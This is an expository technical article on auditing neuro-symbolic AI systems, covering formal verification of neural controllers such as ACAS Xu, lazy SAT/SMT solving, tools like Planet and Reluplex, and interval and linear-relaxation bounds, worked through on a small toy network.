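# Auditing AI systems that combine symbolic rules with learned components

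## What these systems are and what an audit of them claims

Many AI systems combine a rule component with a learned component. The rule component is explicit logic that people wrote to specify conditions, operating modes, permissions and prohibitions. The learned component gets its behaviour from data. It is usually a neural network, a function that passes numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. A training procedure fits the weights to examples. Researchers call the combination neuro-symbolic, and they have built or proposed such systems for aircraft collision avoidance, driving and insurance assessment.

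In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish process audits, which confirm that an organisation has risk-management procedures, from technical audits, which examine what the system decides. A technical audit covers verification, a record of how the system reached each decision, and the ability to correct the system without fully retraining it. Verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for all possible inputs, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Explicit rules give an auditor something to read, but what the system does still depends on the numbers that the network supplies, so Guo and colleagues are too generous in regarding such rules as making a system inherently auditable.

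### Three ways of joining rules to a network

Rules can come after the network and filter or override its output. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for two simplified collision-avoidance programs, HCAS (which advises turns) and VCAS (which advises climbs and descents). A lookup table already gives the right advisory for each situation, but a table for the full-scale system would need at least 4 GiB of memory, and a recent flight computer has only 512 MB. So the team trained networks to reproduce the table, ran them on every entry, and stored the entries they got wrong in a smaller table. When the system runs, a check module looks in the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The networks alone matched 99.65% of entries for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS. Together with their corrections,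 they took up 4.76 MiB and 222.83 MiB respectively. Because the small table corrects every error, the combined system matches the original table on every entry. This would also be true with a poor network, but the correction table would have to be larger.

By NVIDIA's own account, its DRIVE AV driving software is a looser combination, in which an end-to-end AI stack does the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" adds guardrails.

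Rules can also work on symbols that a network extracts from raw input. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, feed one dashcam image to two networks. An object detector reports whether there is a red light and whether there is a car in front, and an action selector chooses between braking and accelerating. Two rules then apply: a red light or a car in front requires braking, and the vehicle must do exactly one of braking and accelerating. Since the networks output probabilities, the rules yield a probability as well. Braking always satisfies them and accelerating satisfies them only on a clear road, so the probability that the rules hold is

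p(brake) + p(accelerate) × (1 − p(red light)) × (1 − p(car in front)).

Suppose the selector assigns probabilities of 0.7 to braking and 0.3 to accelerating, and the detector assigns 0.6 to a red light and 0.8 to a car in front. The probability that the chosen action satisfies both rules is then 0.724. The rules compare the selector's choice with the detector's report, not with the road itself, so if the detector misses a red light and reports no car in front, accelerating satisfies both rules.

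In the remaining arrangement, a learned controller runs in a closed loop, meaning that its outputs change the world and so its own later inputs, while discrete modes determine which part of the controller is active. The standard case is a neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes a system that issues one of five advisories every second: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". It contains 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) explains that each network takes the five remaining measurements and returns a score for each advisory. An advisory therefore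 affects both the aircraft's path and which network runs a second later.

### The form of a claim, and a toy example

An audit needs a statement precise enough to be true or false. Usually, the statement is that for every input in a set X, the system's output satisfies the specification. For a closed loop, X is a set of starting states and the specification applies to everything that happens afterwards. For example, Bak and Tran start with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and require that they never come within 500 feet horizontally while they have no vertical separation.

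A very small system shows the form at work. Let x be a normalised distance reading, where 0 means contact. The network computes

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x),

where ReLU(z) is max(0, z), the nonlinear step in many real networks. The rule commands a speed u: if x is below 0.25, then u = 0; otherwise u = y. The claim is that u is at most 0.7 for all x from 0 to 0.8.

This is an untrained toy example with one input and two ReLU units, and its numbers are chosen so that anyone can check them by hand. At most one of the two terms is positive at any x, so y is the distance between 2x and 1.

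| x | network output y | commanded speed u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The network alone violates the claim. It returns 1, which is full speed, at the point of contact (x = 0), and its output stays above 0.7 until x reaches 0.15. The combination satisfies the claim. The rule sets u to 0 when x is below 0.25. As x increases from 0.25 to 0.5, the speed falls from 0.5 to 0. It then rises to 0.6 at x = 0.8, its highest value in the range.

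Either of two small changes would make the claim false. If X extended to 0.9, u would be 0.8 at that point. If the rule stopped the vehicle only below 0.1, nothing would override the network's output of 0.8 at x = 0.1.

### Why checking the parts does not settle the whole

An auditor who examined only the toy network would reject a system that meets its claim. A component's error matters to the extent that it affects the behaviour the specification covers. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) bases a search method on this idea. In a model of automatic emergency braking with a neural perception component, the method uses an analysis of the network's mistakes to guide the search for runs in which the whole system breaks its specification.

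The reverse case, in which every part passes its check but the whole system fails, is more dangerous. Much of the work on the ACAS Xu networks concerned properties of a single network run, such as whether the network advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. As Bak and Tran point out, a network can satisfy such properties and still guide the aircraft into a collision, because safety also depends on how the aircraft responds and what the system advises next. They analysed the whole loop and usually found near mid-air collisions in under a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving off the intruder's straight path, and the system turned it back toward that path. In another, the advisory flipped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder wrapped from −π to π. Bak and Tran think that jump is a likely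 cause. It comes from how the system encodes an angle, and inspecting the network's weights would not reveal it.

Testing the whole system helps, but even millions of tests can miss unsafe behaviour. *Reluplex* (2017), which presents an early solver for proving properties of networks, notes that the 1.5 million simulated aircraft encounters run in a previous certification effort cannot prove the absence of faulty behaviour. Bak and Tran later ran a hundred batches of that size under their own assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 unsafe paths on average. With vertical separation shrinking over time, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the hundred batches found no unsafe paths even though the system was demonstrably unsafe.

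The same kind of failure has hurt someone on a public road. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise automated vehicle, which braked but still hit her. According to the recall document published by NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, the Cruise system mislabelled the impact as a lateral collision and tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her forward. Pulling over may be a sensible response to a side impact, but here the wrong label triggered it, and she would have been dragged whether that label came from a neural network or from ordinary code.

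*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that system failures frequently come from violated operating assumptions, interactions between components, or a series of decisions that each looked plausible. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the engineering practice of optimising modules separately, which produces a pipeline with no formal guarantee about its overall behaviour.

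Proofs about parts can still add up to a proof about the whole if someone also proves the joints. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, split the task into three lemmas:

1. The symbolic program is safe with any component in the network's place that has a certain property, stated in real-world units.
2. Any network with a matching property on its own normalised numbers has the real-world property once the program translates its inputs and outputs.
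3. The actual network has that property on normalised numbers.

Their example is a car on a road six units wide, in a shifting crosswind, with an imperfect position sensor. The controller's property refers to positions in metres, but the network receives them rescaled to between 0 and 1. Tools for reasoning about programs handle the first lemma well and network verifiers handle the third, but neither suits the second. Daggitt and colleagues call this the embedding gap. The toy system also has an embedding gap. If x = 1 stands for 20 metres, the rule stops the vehicle within 5 metres of an obstacle. If a different sensor made x = 1 stand for 10 metres, every formula above would remain true, but the stopping distance would halve.

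### What makes a proof trustworthy

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false claim proved. It is complete if it proves every true claim, given enough time. Our hand analysis of the toy example was sound and complete, but exact analysis soon becomes slow on real networks. Exact tools, including SMT solvers that split the logic from the arithmetic, can take minutes on a single input. Marabou, a leading exact tool, averaged 314 seconds per image when Manginas and colleagues ran it on a small network that reads handwritten digits.

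The usual solution is to analyse a simpler model, called an abstraction, in place of the real system. An abstraction is an over-approximation if it includes every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. Let R be the set of input–output pairs that the real system can produce, A the set that the abstraction allows, and G the set that meets the specification. An over-approximation guarantees that R lies inside A. If the analysis shows that A lies inside G, then R does too, so the proof also holds for the real system. A violation found in the abstraction may not occur in the real system, because a pair in A but outside G may not belong to R.

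Suppose an auditor of the toy example knows only that y is between 0 and 1. This bound is a correct over-approximation for x from 0 to 0.8, but it allows x = 0.5 with u = 1, which breaks the claim. The real network returns 0 at x = 0.5, so this is a spurious counterexample, meaning a violation that the abstraction allows but the real system cannot produce. The auditor can remove it through refinement, which means making the abstraction more precise. If the auditor can establish that y is at most 0.6 whenever x is between 0.25 and 0.8, the spurious counterexample disappears and the claim follows. Finding such bounds for a network too large to work out by hand is a separate subject.

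Over-approximation thus keeps soundness but gives up completeness, which affects how to read published results. Manginas and colleagues tried to prove that driving rules keep a probability above 0.5 on dashcam images under every small change to the pixels. Their method proved this for 82.64% of images when each pixel value could move by 0.0001, and for none at 0.001. The zero means only that the method could prove nothing at the larger setting, and the system may still be robust on some of those images. In a separate test, on sums of five handwritten digits, the method certified 76.67% of cases, and a slower variant that treated the addition rules exactly certified 78.31%. At least 1.6% of all cases were therefore robust but not certified by the faster method.

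Some simplified models are not over-approximations. Bak and Tran round the aircraft's state to a grid before running the networks, which leaves a finite number of cases to check. The rounded system is close to the original but does not contain all of its behaviours. They proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but they state that this does not prove the original safe. An operator who wanted the guarantee would have to deploy the rounding step too. They replay each violation they find on the original networks, and if it is spurious, they refine the grid and search again.

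### What an auditor needs besides the verdict

An auditor learns very little from the word "verified" alone and first needs the exact claim, including the set X. Christensen and colleagues report 100% agreement with a lookup table at the points of a grid. In operation, the system moves each measurement to the nearest grid point. The guarantee does not cover whether that point's advisory suits the true position, or whether the table itself keeps aircraft apart.

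The auditor also has to know which model the analysis covered. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full operating range of ACAS Xu would require roughly 10,000 times as many states. They present their system sizes as a demonstration of the method, not as a guide to what a certified product would need.

Assumptions need the same care, because idealized conditions make a violation stronger evidence but limit what a proof covers. Bak and Tran assume an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, perfect sensors, and advisories that take effect exactly and at once. A collision under those conditions is strong evidence against the system, which ought to cope with the easiest case, while a proof covers only that case. Daggitt and colleagues include their assumptions in the claim itself, which is that the car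 never leaves the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Readers therefore know what to measure on a real road before relying on the claim.

Finally, somebody else must be able to check the result. A violation is easy to check because the evidence is an input. In the toy network, anyone can enter x = 0 and see that the output is 1. A proof that covers every input is harder to check. Christensen and colleagues published their trained networks, correction tables and code so that outsiders could repeat the whole sweep. Earlier studies of the same design had made this impossible by withholding the details. When repeating the analysis would take too much computation, or the verification tool itself is in doubt, the tool can produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

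## Lazy solving: separating the logic from the arithmetic

An exact solver proves a claim by searching for a violation. To show that the toy system never commands a speed above 0.7, the solver looks for an x between 0 and 0.8 that makes u greater than 0.7. The claim is false if the solver finds one and true if it shows that none exists. There are infinitely many values of x, but the system can behave in only a few ways, because the rule either fires or doesn't and each ReLU either passes its input through or returns 0. Once a solver has settled those choices, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and these are easy to solve. Lazy solving uses one program to make the choices and another to do the arithmetic.

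### Satisfiability, with and without numbers

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses. Each clause is a set of alternatives, such as "p or not q", at least one of which must be true.

Most SAT solvers descend from a procedure of the early 1960s known as DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) describes its modern form. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. If they are all false, the solver traces the failure to the guesses that caused it and records a new clause forbidding that combination. It then goes back to the point where the new clause would have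 changed the search, skipping guesses that had nothing to do with the failure. By 2006 such solvers could handle industrial problems with tens of thousands of variables and millions of clauses.

An SMT solver (satisfiability modulo theories) also accepts conditions from some mathematical theory, such as inequalities between real numbers. The choice of theory affects how hard the problem is to solve. As Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues (2009) explain in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an algorithm can decide whether a list of linear inequalities over the reals has a solution in time that grows polynomially with the list's length. If the formula can multiply unknowns together, the time can grow doubly exponentially, and if those unknowns are integers, no algorithm can decide every case. ReLU networks avoid these harder problems because training has already fixed the weights, so the network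 only multiplies unknowns by known numbers.

### The loop

A solver could list every combination of conditions that satisfies the logic and test each one with arithmetic, but the list usually grows exponentially. The lazy approach produces combinations one at a time and learns from each failure:

1. Replace each arithmetic condition with a Boolean variable, which is simply true or false.
2. Ask the SAT solver for an assignment that satisfies the remaining logic. If there is none, the original formula has no solution either.
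3. Ask an arithmetic solver whether the conditions in that assignment can all hold together. If they can, the numbers it finds solve the original formula.
4. If they cannot, get from the arithmetic solver a small set of conditions that clash, and add a clause forbidding that set.
5. Return to step 2.

*A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Monniaux, 2017) gives a small example. The task is to find x and y such that x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1, and either x ≤ 0 or x + y ≤ 0. The SAT solver, which treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable, first picks x ≤ 0. The arithmetic solver finds that this contradicts x ≥ 1, and a new clause forbids the pair. The SAT solver then picks x + y ≤ 0, which contradicts x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 together. Once a clause forbids that combination, no assignment is left, so the formula has no solution.

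Researchers call this design DPLL(T), where T stands for the theory. Monniaux considers the name improper and prefers CDCL(T), after conflict-driven clause learning, the method modern solvers use.

The formula with letters in place of inequalities is an over-approximation of the original. Every real solution corresponds to some assignment of the letters, but some assignments correspond to no real numbers. An assignment that fails the arithmetic check is a spurious counterexample, and the new clause that rules it out is a refinement. The loop is therefore sound. For linear arithmetic it is also complete, because there are finitely many assignments and each failed check removes at least one.

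### Why explanations should be short

After a failed check, the solver could always forbid the entire assignment. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues warn against this because the resulting clause may contain thousands of conditions in a large problem. It would also remove only one assignment. A clause that mentions k of the n Boolean variables rules out 2^(n−k) of the 2^n assignments, or 1/2^k of them. A clause with five conditions therefore removes one assignment in 32, while a clause with fifty removes about one in 10^15.

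In an example from Barrett and colleagues, the solver has six arithmetic conditions in force when the check fails, but only three of them clash:

3x₁ − x₃ > 6,  x₃ = 3x₅ + 4,  x₁ − x₅ ≤ 1.

Substituting the equation into the inequality on its left gives x₁ > x₅ + 10/3, which contradicts x₁ ≤ x₅ + 1. The explanation leaves out the other three conditions. The solver had guessed the first two of the conflicting conditions before anything else. Given those two, the new clause forces x₁ − x₅ > 1, so the solver can return to that point and undo two later guesses at once.

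The arithmetic solver can also help before it finds a contradiction. In the same example, 3x₁ − x₃ > 6 and 2x₂ − x₃ ≤ 2 together imply that 3x₁ − 2x₂ > 4. The formula contains the condition 3x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 3, which must therefore be false, so the SAT solver does not have to guess its value. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues call this theory propagation and found that it had a crucial effect on speed. Most solvers also check partial assignments, which avoids completing ones that cannot work, though each extra check takes time.

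### The toy system, step by step

The toy system needs three Boolean variables. Let r mean that the rule fires, a that the first ReLU is active and b that the second ReLU is active. A ReLU counts as active when its input is at least 0. If h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two ReLUs, a violation of the claim has to satisfy all of the following:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.8 and u > 0.7.
- If r, then x < 0.25 and u = 0. If not r, then x ≥ 0.25 and u = h₁ + h₂.
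- If a, then 2x − 1 ≥ 0 and h₁ = 2x − 1. If not a, then 2x − 1 < 0 and h₁ = 0.
- If b, then 1 − 2x ≥ 0 and h₂ = 1 − 2x. If not b, then 1 − 2x < 0 and h₂ = 0.

Three variables allow eight assignments, and five arithmetic checks dispose of them all.

| Case checked | Result of the arithmetic | New clause | Assignments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fires | u = 0, which is not above 0.7 | not r | 4 |
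| Rule silent, only first ReLU active | 2x − 1 > 0.7 needs x > 0.85, but x stops at 0.8 | r or not a or b | 1 |
| Rule silent, only second ReLU active | 1 − 2x > 0.7 needs x < 0.15, but the rule fires there | r or a or not b | 1 |
| Rule silent, both ReLUs active | x = 0.5, so u = 0 | r or not a or not b | 1 |
| Rule silent, neither ReLU active | 2x would have to be both below and above 1 | a or b | 1 |

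The number of checks depends on how the arithmetic solver explains each failure. Suppose the SAT solver starts by making r, a and b all true. This assignment fails both because the rule sets u to 0, which contradicts u > 0.7, and because x cannot be below 0.25 (as r requires) and at least 0.5 (as a requires). If the arithmetic solver reports the conflict between r and u > 0.7, it rules out four assignments. If it reports the conflict between r and a, it rules out only two. If it forbids only the full assignment each time, the search takes eight checks.

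The failed checks also show that a violation needs x above 0.85 if only the first ReLU is active, and x below 0.15 if only the second is. So the claim stays true until somebody extends the range past 0.85 or lowers the rule's threshold below 0.15.

Without the rule, u is h₁ + h₂ everywhere, and the requirement that x be at least 0.25 disappears. Every x from 0 up to but not including 0.15 then solves the case with only the second ReLU active. The arithmetic solver returns one of these values, say x = 0.1, where the network outputs 0.8.

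### Translating everything at the start

Eager solving, the older alternative, first translates the arithmetic into logic, then runs a SAT solver once. For the toy system, the translation would include a clause stating that r and a cannot both be true. The lazy loop didn't need that clause because it had already ruled out r.

Eager solving works with any SAT solver, and the arithmetic restricts the search from the first guess. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues credit it with impressive results in verifying processor designs. Its weakness is that the translation can be very large. Barrett and colleagues give worst cases for a method that assigns a Boolean variable to each condition and then adds enough clauses to preserve the arithmetic. For equalities between variables, the added part grows with the cube of the number of equalities. For conditions of the form x − y ≤ c it can grow exponentially,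 and for arbitrary linear conditions doubly exponentially. They say this blow-up does seem to occur in practice. The input to a ReLU is typically a weighted sum of many unknowns, so neural networks fall into the class with the doubly exponential worst case.

A solver can compromise between the two by adding a few small, obvious facts at the start, for example that x = 0 and x = 1 cannot both hold, and leaving the rest to the lazy loop. Barrett and colleagues report significant speed-ups from this. How many facts are worth working out in advance depends on how often the solver will reuse them.

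### From general solvers to neural networks

General SMT solvers did badly on neural networks. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) reports that one early study used networks with 6 nodes and another found 26 nodes already challenging. Those studies used smooth activation functions, but ReLU networks were also difficult because the solver had to go through many combinations of active and inactive units.

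*Reluplex*, one of two specialised tools that appeared in 2017, builds the ReLU into the arithmetic solver itself. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear inequalities, so that a ReLU's input and output can temporarily be inconsistent. The solver tries to fix the inconsistency by adjusting values, and splits the ReLU into an active and an inactive case only if that keeps failing. Ehlers reports that this scaled orders of magnitude better than the general solvers MathSAT and Yices. It also fits what Barrett, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues had argued in *Splitting on Demand in SAT Modulo Theories*, that an arithmetic solver that needs to consider separate cases should hand them to the SAT engine, and only when it has to.

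In Ehlers's tool, Planet, the SAT solver still chooses which ReLUs are active, and a linear programming solver checks whether any input fits the choices made so far. Planet also puts straight-line bounds on each undecided ReLU, so a check can fail long before the SAT solver has decided every unit. In the toy system, this would reduce five checks to three. When the rule does not apply, the bounds cap the speed at 0.6 if the first ReLU is active and at 0.6875 if it is inactive, whether or not the second ReLU is active.

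Planet uses elastic filtering to shorten its explanations. To every constraint that came from a choice about a unit, it adds a variable that allows the constraint to be violated and measures by how much. It then finds the solution with the least overall violation, makes the most violated constraint strict again, and repeats the process until the strict constraints contradict one another. Those constraints form the explanation, and any that never had to be violated are left out.

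Ehlers tested Planet on a network of 1,341 nodes that reads handwritten digits. Starting from an image of a 3, Planet proved in under two minutes that changing each pixel outside a fixed border by up to 8% of the intensity range would never make the network read a 4. At 12% it ran for four hours without an answer. Ehlers also asked for an image that the network would score as a 2 by a given margin over all other digits. Planet found one in about 33 minutes for a margin of 30, and proved in under five minutes that none exists for a margin of 50. It timed out at 35, between those two margins, so a timeout may mean that the claim is close to the boundary between true and false.

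A comparison in the same paper suggests that the straight-line bounds accounted for much of Planet's speed. On 500 queries about a collision-prediction network, Yices and the commercial optimiser Gurobi were too slow for practical use. When Ehlers gave them his bounds as extra constraints, both improved, and Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet in most cases.

### A robot that steers by laser scanner

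Planet and *Reluplex* check a network's outputs for a given set of inputs. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) uses the lazy loop to compute a set of starting states from which a robot never touches an obstacle or the outer wall. The robot moves in two dimensions among obstacles with straight edges. A LiDAR scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in a number of fixed directions, and a ReLU network turns the measurements into a control input. The robot's next state is a linear function of its current state and that input.

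The scanner is the first difficulty, because its measurements jump when the robot moves and a laser beam slips off the end of one wall onto another much farther away. Sun and colleagues divide the floor into regions within which each beam always hits the same edge, so the measurements there are a linear function of the robot's position plus a constant. A scene with 8 obstacle corners and 8 beams gave 111 regions. One with 12 corners and 298 beams gave 142,487 regions, which took 87 seconds to compute.

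The regions become the states of a finite-state abstraction, a simple model that moves from one region to another. If the robot's state also includes quantities such as speed, the method divides these into small intervals as well. A simulation relation pairs each real state of the robot with an abstract state of the model. Whenever the robot moves to a new real state, the model must be able to move to an abstract state paired with it. Every path of the robot then has a counterpart in the model, so the model is an over-approximation of the closed loop.

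To build the model, the algorithm first allows a jump between every two regions, then deletes each jump that a solver can prove impossible. Next, it marks every region that touches an obstacle as unsafe, then marks every region with a jump to an unsafe one, and repeats this last step until nothing changes. Starting points in the remaining regions are safe. Extra jumps in the model can only increase the number of regions marked unsafe, so the method may reject some safe starting points but never accepts an unsafe one.

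The analysis depends on a query about a single jump, which asks whether the network sends the robot from any position in one region into the other. Lazy solving splits this query between two solvers. Each ReLU gets a Boolean variable for its phase (active or inactive). A SAT solver proposes phases without using the network's weights, the robot's dynamics or the geometry, and a convex programming solver then checks the proposal against all three. Convex programming covers linear programming and some curved constraints, and pairing it with a SAT solver in this way is known as satisfiability modulo convex programming. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014) had used a similar design in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, where each Boolean variable represents whether an attacker has corrupted a particular sensor.

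If the phases are impossible, the convex solver returns an irreducible infeasible set, which is a group of constraints that cannot all hold but would be satisfiable if any one of them were dropped. Sun and colleagues call it the most succinct explanation, which is slightly too strong because the same conflict may contain a smaller irreducible set. In the toy system with r and a both true, r conflicts with a and also with u > 0.7. Both conflicts are irreducible, but the second rules out twice as many assignments.

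The largest gain came from working out some conflicts in advance. Before checking any particular jump out of a region, the algorithm finds which combinations of phases can occur anywhere inside that region. It records the conflicts it encounters and reuses them in every query about jumps out of the region. A network with 32 neurons has 2^32 combinations, about 4.3 billion, but only 11 could occur in the region tested.

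The next table shows how the cost of this preprocessing varied with the shape of the network.

| Hidden layers | Neurons in total | Possible phase combinations | Conflicts recorded | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 11 | 60 | 2.8 s |
| 1 | 102 | 68 | 364 | 43 s |
| 2 | 102 | 58 | 5,629 | 293 s |
| 1 | 702 | 1,722 | 6,521 | 8,813 s |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 72,051 | 12,620 s |

For a network with 102 neurons in one hidden layer, the solver answered a jump query in 7.2 seconds with the recorded conflicts, but had not finished after an hour without them. The 43 seconds of preprocessing would have saved time even for a single query. For a network with 32 neurons in three hidden layers, the recorded conflicts reduced the time from 389 seconds to 0.4 seconds.

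These times are for individual steps. Sun and colleagues do not report computing a safe set for a complete floor plan, which could take much longer. Even 111 regions make more than 12,000 ordered pairs, and at 7 seconds per query, checking them all would take about a day. To reduce the number of queries, the algorithm first groups regions and tries to rule out a jump to a whole group at once.

The model also limits the guarantee. It assumes a noise-free scanner that keeps the same heading as the robot moves. It defines safety only at whole time steps, so a fast robot could cut across the corner of an obstacle between steps. It also treats the convex solver's answers as exact. Shoukry and colleagues had pointed out in their earlier work that such solvers usually calculate with rounded numbers, and had stated their own guarantee only up to a tolerance. Here, a rounding error that made a possible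 jump look impossible would remove that jump from the model.

### Where laziness stops paying

The lazy loop is fast when a few failures rule out most of the search, and long explanations of those failures prevent this. When Planet timed out on the digit image at 12% noise, its output showed that it was learning long clauses, which Ehlers took as a sign of a difficult problem. Each long clause removed only a tiny share of the remaining combinations.

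Depth makes explanations longer. A unit in the first hidden layer receives a linear function of the network's input, so a conflict there may involve only one or two units. The input to a unit in the third layer becomes linear only after the solver has chosen phases for the units before it, so an explanation may have to name many of them. Sun and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Spreading 102 neurons over two layers slightly reduced the number of possible phase combinations, from 68 to 58, but multiplied the recorded conflicts by fifteen. The network with 62 neurons in three layers took longer to preprocess than the one with 702 neurons in a single layer. Sun and colleagues also suggest that conflicts in early layers are more powerful. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify unless the number of layers is also known.

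The number of undecided ReLUs, those active for some inputs in X and inactive for others, also matters. Over the toy system's full range, both ReLUs are undecided. If x ran only from 0.6 to 0.8, the first would always be active and the second always inactive, the rule would never fire, and a single arithmetic check would settle the claim. An auditor can exploit this by dividing X into smaller pieces, but then has more pieces to check. In the robot experiments, the number of possible phase combinations generally grew with the size of the region, ranging from 3 to 55 for one network with two hidden layers.

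Improving the loop probably won't remove the worst case, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Given the right phases for a violation, a solver can confirm it quickly, but no known algorithm finds such phases quickly for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A particular network can still be much easier than the worst case, as the 11 combinations out of 4.3 billion show, but nobody can promise in advance that the next one will be.

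### What solvers of 2025 and 2026 do differently

The established SMT solvers still run the conflict-driven loop. In *Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic*, Cen, Ebler and Fong (2026) list Z3, cvc5, Yices 2 and MathSAT 5 among them and criticise the loop for using parallel hardware poorly. Specialised network verifiers have changed more. The leading ones now rely on fast linear bounds and split a ReLU into cases only where the bounds are inconclusive.

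Cen and colleagues replace the loop with a search by gradient descent, the step-by-step improvement method also used to train networks. Their solver, FourierSMT, turns each constraint into a function that equals −1 when the constraint holds and 1 when it fails. The weighted sum of these functions reaches its lowest conceivable value exactly when every constraint holds. To give the search a slope to follow, the solver lets each Boolean variable take any value between −1 and 1 and smooths the arithmetic conditions with random noise. It gradually reduces the noise, rounds the Boolean variables back to true or false, and tests the result on the original formula. Much of this work can run in parallel. On scheduling and placement problems with up to 10,000 variables and 700,000 constraints, Cen and colleagues report that FourierSMT runs up to eight times as fast as leading solvers.

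This speed helps an auditor find counterexamples but not prove safety. FourierSMT returns either a solution or "unknown", because gradient descent may settle at a point that is only better than those nearby. A solution is as good as one from any other solver, but the method can never show that no solution exists, which a proof of safety requires. Without its rule, the toy system has a counterexample at x = 0.1, which FourierSMT could find. With the rule in place, the claim is true, and the only correct answer FourierSMT could give is "unknown".

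## Replacing the network with a simpler over-approximation

Bounding methods compute a limit that the network's output cannot exceed for any input in X, instead of searching for a violation. If the limit meets the specification, the network does too. They get this limit by replacing the network with something simpler, such as a range of numbers, a set of straight lines or a smaller network.

In the toy system, the rule handles every x below 0.25, so the claim holds if the network's output y is at most 0.7 for x from 0.25 to 0.8. The true maximum there is 0.6, so a method can overestimate it by up to 0.1 and still prove the claim.

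### Intervals

The method that needs the least computation tracks the lowest and highest value each unit can take. For a weighted sum, the highest value combines the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of the inputs with negative weights. The lowest value does the reverse. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0. The calculation takes little more work than running the network twice.

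When x is between 0.25 and 0.8, 2x − 1 is between −0.5 and 0.6, so the first ReLU's output is between 0 and 0.6. Similarly, 1 − 2x is between −0.6 and 0.5, so the second ReLU's output is between 0 and 0.5. Adding the upper limits gives y ≤ 1.1. This bound is above 0.7, so it does not prove the claim.

The bound of 1.1 is valid, but no x produces a value near it, because the first ReLU reaches 0.6 only at x = 0.8 and the second reaches 0.5 only at x = 0.25. Each interval is exact, but adding them introduces error because it ignores the fact that both ReLUs receive the same x. In a real network, hundreds of units may share the same inputs, and the error compounds because each layer's inflated ranges become the next layer's inputs.

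Splitting the range of x fixes this. When x is between 0.25 and 0.5, the first ReLU always returns 0 and the second returns at most 0.5, so y ≤ 0.5. When x is between 0.5 and 0.8, the second always returns 0 and the first returns at most 0.6, so y ≤ 0.6. The two pieces cover every x in question, so the claim holds.

The cut can fall somewhere other than 0.5, where the network's output changes direction. For any piece from a to b that contains 0.5, the interval bound is 2(b − 0.5) + 2(0.5 − a), which is twice the width of the piece. Cutting the range in the middle, at 0.525, leaves a left piece 0.275 wide with a bound of 0.55, and a right piece with a bound of 0.6. A program can therefore prove the claim by halving the range, without any information about the network's shape.

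### Straight lines

Linear relaxation keeps x in the calculation. It bounds each ReLU by straight lines in the ReLU's own input z. If z is never negative over the range, the ReLU equals z, and if z is never positive, the ReLU equals 0, so neither case needs an approximation. For an undecided ReLU, whose input lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, the upper line is

ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l).

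The upper bound is the line from (l, 0) to (h, h), which lies on or above the ReLU's graph between z = l and z = h. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound.

In the toy network, l = −0.5 and h = 0.6 for the first ReLU, and l = −0.6 and h = 0.5 for the second. Substituting z = 2x − 1 and z = 1 − 2x gives

ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ 0.6(2x − 0.5)/1.1,
ReLU(1 − 2x) ≤ 0.5(1.6 − 2x)/1.1,

and adding them gives

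y ≤ (0.2x + 0.5)/1.1.

One line rises with x and the other falls, so most of the slope cancels. Interval arithmetic cannot produce this cancellation because it has already replaced x with numbers. The remaining expression is largest at x = 0.8, where it equals 0.6, so linear relaxation proves the claim without splitting.

The toy example makes the method look better than it is, because the output is highest at an end of the range, where the lines touch the ReLUs. The overestimate is greatest at z = 0, where the ReLU returns 0 and the line gives −lh/(h − l). This is about 0.27 for each ReLU here, so at x = 0.5 the combined bound is about 0.55, although the network returns 0. Narrowing the range helps because halving both l and h halves the overestimate.

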